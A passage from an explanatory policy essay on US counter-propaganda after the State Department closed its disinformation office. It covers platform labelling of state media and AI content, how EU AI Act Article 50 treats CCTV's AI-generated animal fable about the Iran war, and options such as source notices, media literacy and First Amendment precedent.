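The approach has since become more settled. In October the department explained its strategy at the request of Congress, where some were wary of its methods as the elections approached. Intelligence Online's *Influenceurs, décentralisation… la stratégie de contre-propagande de Marco Rubio remodelée* (2026) describes a decentralised strategy that uses influencers and promotes free expression as an answer to disinformation. The department had not entirely stopped analysing foreign propaganda.

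### Was it right to close the central office?

The cable gave embassies work that a central office in Washington used to lead. In 2025 the State Department closed its Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference hub. The hub's predecessor, the Global Engagement Center, had lost its funding just before Trump returned to office, according to The Guardian's *US directs embassies to team up against foreign ‘hostility’*.

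Supporters of closing it cited free speech. Republicans such as Representative Jim Jordan alleged that officials, outside groups and the platforms' moderation teams formed a "censorship industrial complex" that suppressed conservatives. Focusing on foreign content does not fully answer this concern, because Americans share foreign posts and sometimes agree with them. The American blogger who used CCTV's film to attack the Iran war, for example, was expressing a personal opinion. Critics also objected to a grant from the Global Engagement Center to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated some American conservative outlets as risky for advertisers.

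In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about the Biden administration's contacts with social media platforms, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not traced their injuries to specific government communications. The Court did not decide when such contacts become unconstitutional.

Defenders of the Global Engagement Center point out that its job was to study foreign campaigns. It had funded work on Chinese influence campaigns. A newsletter writer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, had dealt with the center and thought it "rightly focused on countering foreign interference". The writer also doubted that individual embassies, many already busy with diplomatic crises, could take on well-funded state operations that had run for years.

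Klonick sees the cable as a reversal, because the political coalition that had condemned cooperation between government and platforms was now recommending one privately owned platform, X, for state messaging. Her criticism is fair, although advising diplomats to use X differs from pressing X to delete posts.

The free-speech argument is much stronger against paying groups to rate American outlets than against analysing foreign videos and publishing the results. The department could have stopped those payments and continued to publish its analysis of foreign videos.

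The dispute continues. On 25 November 2026 the department published emails and other records as the "USAID Files" and accused the former American aid agency of pursuing a censorship agenda. *Why is the US government using Russian propaganda tactics to smear Americans?* (Fivenson and Friends of USAID, 2026) calls the accusation false. Fivenson is not a neutral source, because he appears in the files himself.

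### What labels do platforms use?

Platforms have one kind of notice for state media accounts and another for AI content. They revise the rules often, so the table shows when each rule began.

| Platform | State media notice | AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | None since April 2023, when it dropped the labels it had introduced in 2020 | Since March 2026, a penalty for unlabelled AI videos of armed conflict |
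| Facebook and Instagram | Since 2020 | Since 2024; users must declare realistic video and audio |
| YouTube | Since 2018, for publishers with government funding | Since 2024; creators must declare realistic content but not obvious animation |
| TikTok | Since 2022 | Since 2023; users must label realistic content |

X's penalty is a temporary suspension from its creator payment programme, according to R Street Institute's *Did the ayatollah body-slam Trump?*. This affects only people who earn money from their posts. The penalty also might not apply to the Golden Flow Valley film, because X would have to decide whether the film's battle between an eagle and cats counts as an armed conflict.

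Platforms normally apply state media labels based on the account that posts a video. If a private user downloads a CCTV film, adds subtitles and uploads it, the platform treats it as that user's post. The copy that drew over a million views on X would therefore have had no state media label, and X would not have put one on CCTV's own post either. If the user kept the opening, the AI label on the title card may still have been visible, so an English speaker could easily have learned that the film was made with AI but not that it came from a Chinese broadcaster.

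### Is an animal fable a deepfake under EU law?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains its transparency rules, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed some deadlines for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 50 requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to label them visibly. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also count things that could plausibly exist as "existing", but not creatures that defy nature and could not mislead anyone.

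The Commission's list of things that are not deepfakes includes a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese. Persian cats who discuss military strategy are almost certainly not deepfakes either, nor are the doves in Xinhua's clip.

A deepfake must closely resemble its subject, and a classroom of kittens does not look like the real school in Minab. CCTV's film therefore does not qualify, even though it distorts real events and the guidelines also mention truthfulness. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Even if the court disagreed with the Commission, CCTV would not have to label the film, because deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 are exempt.

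Realistic clips of Trump are harder to classify. For obviously satirical, artistic or fictional works, the Act requires only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. The Commission gives the example of an altered picture that places a politician in a scene to mock his policies. A new version of Xinhua's clip of Trump dragging a penguin would probably qualify for this lighter rule if it were realistic enough to count as a deepfake. But the ordinary labelling rule applies to deepfakes that both inform and entertain, so a news agency that puts such a clip in a news report could lose the lighter treatment.

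The Act can apply to publishers outside the EU, because posting a deepfake on the open internet counts as foreseeing its use in the EU. The final guidelines exempt deepfakes that individuals make and share on social media in a personal capacity. heise's *AI Transparency* reported in May that a draft would have required labels on privately made content that could influence political opinion once someone posted it on social media. People and platforms that only pass on someone else's AI content also have no labelling duty under Article 50. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and they can choose to mark deepfakes prominently as one way of doing so.

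A different part of Article 50 does cover cartoons, because it requires companies that provide AI generators to put a machine-readable mark on their output, whether or not it looks real. Systems on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voluntary code of practice recommends signed metadata together with an invisible watermark, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

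These marks identify content as artificial, not the person or government behind it.

### What would help instead?

AI labels work best when a viewer might mistake a fake for a recording, which is why Trump's AI video of soldiers praying on a runway needed one. The Golden Flow Valley film did not need a label, but its viewers do not know who made it, that it leaves out Israel, or that American investigators blamed the school bombing on a targeting error.

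Jessica Brandt, who once led the US intelligence community's work against foreign influence, made a similar point about Iran's videos in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*. She argued that governments designed sanctions and exposure for covert campaigns, and labels and watermarks for deceptive AI, and that neither set of tools works against a government that jokes under its own name. One of her headings reads "You can't fact-check a joke", but journalists can check a claim inside one, such as Explosive Media's story about a captured American airman.

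Labelling the source would address the gap more directly than labelling the technology. Foreign viewers would learn from a short notice that CCTV answers to the Communist Party, which the pictures do not show. To cover private copies, platforms could match videos automatically. People's Daily already advises Chinese rights holders to give platforms video fingerprints for catching unlicensed remixes, and platforms could use the same method to attach notices to copies of state films. Community Notes could add such notices on X without new technology, although Klonick cites academic criticism that organised groups can manipulate them.

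Source labels also cause disputes. In 2023 Twitter labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated". NPR rejected the label because it has editorial independence, and Twitter soon dropped such labels. A fair system would need a published test of government control and would also have to label the White House's videos. A notice on a private user's post should give the video's origin without implying that the user works for Beijing.

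Media literacy teaching could cover what labels leave out. A class could compare the film with a timeline of the war and ask why no animal represents Israel or China. This would also help with American and Iranian videos. But teaching is slow, and most adults who see these videos will never have taken such a class.

Some American commentators want a reply in kind. DT Next's *Strategic defiance*, an essay from May, calls for public messages that are "clever, shareable and fluent in the cultural idiom" of their audience. *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the United States should build up the resources and legal powers for such contests. But the White House's strike videos were already shareable, and they gave foreign critics more material. Brandt herself warns that the format favours underdogs, that the United States cannot credibly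 claim to be one, and that Washington could look intimidated by plastic toys. A factual answer would be safer. For instance, the department could publish the findings on the Minab school, even though they are embarrassing.

Democracies can also leave the videos alone as lawful speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The publication in the case was the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine. The justices ruled that the law burdened Americans' right to receive the material.

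A rule that made Americans ask permission to watch CCTV's eagle animation would face the same objection, but a rule requiring a notice about its source would be easier to defend. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld a law that classed three Canadian films as "political propaganda" and required disclosures about their foreign source, partly because anyone could still show the films. There is little evidence that the animations change many minds abroad, so a source notice is about as much intervention as they justify.
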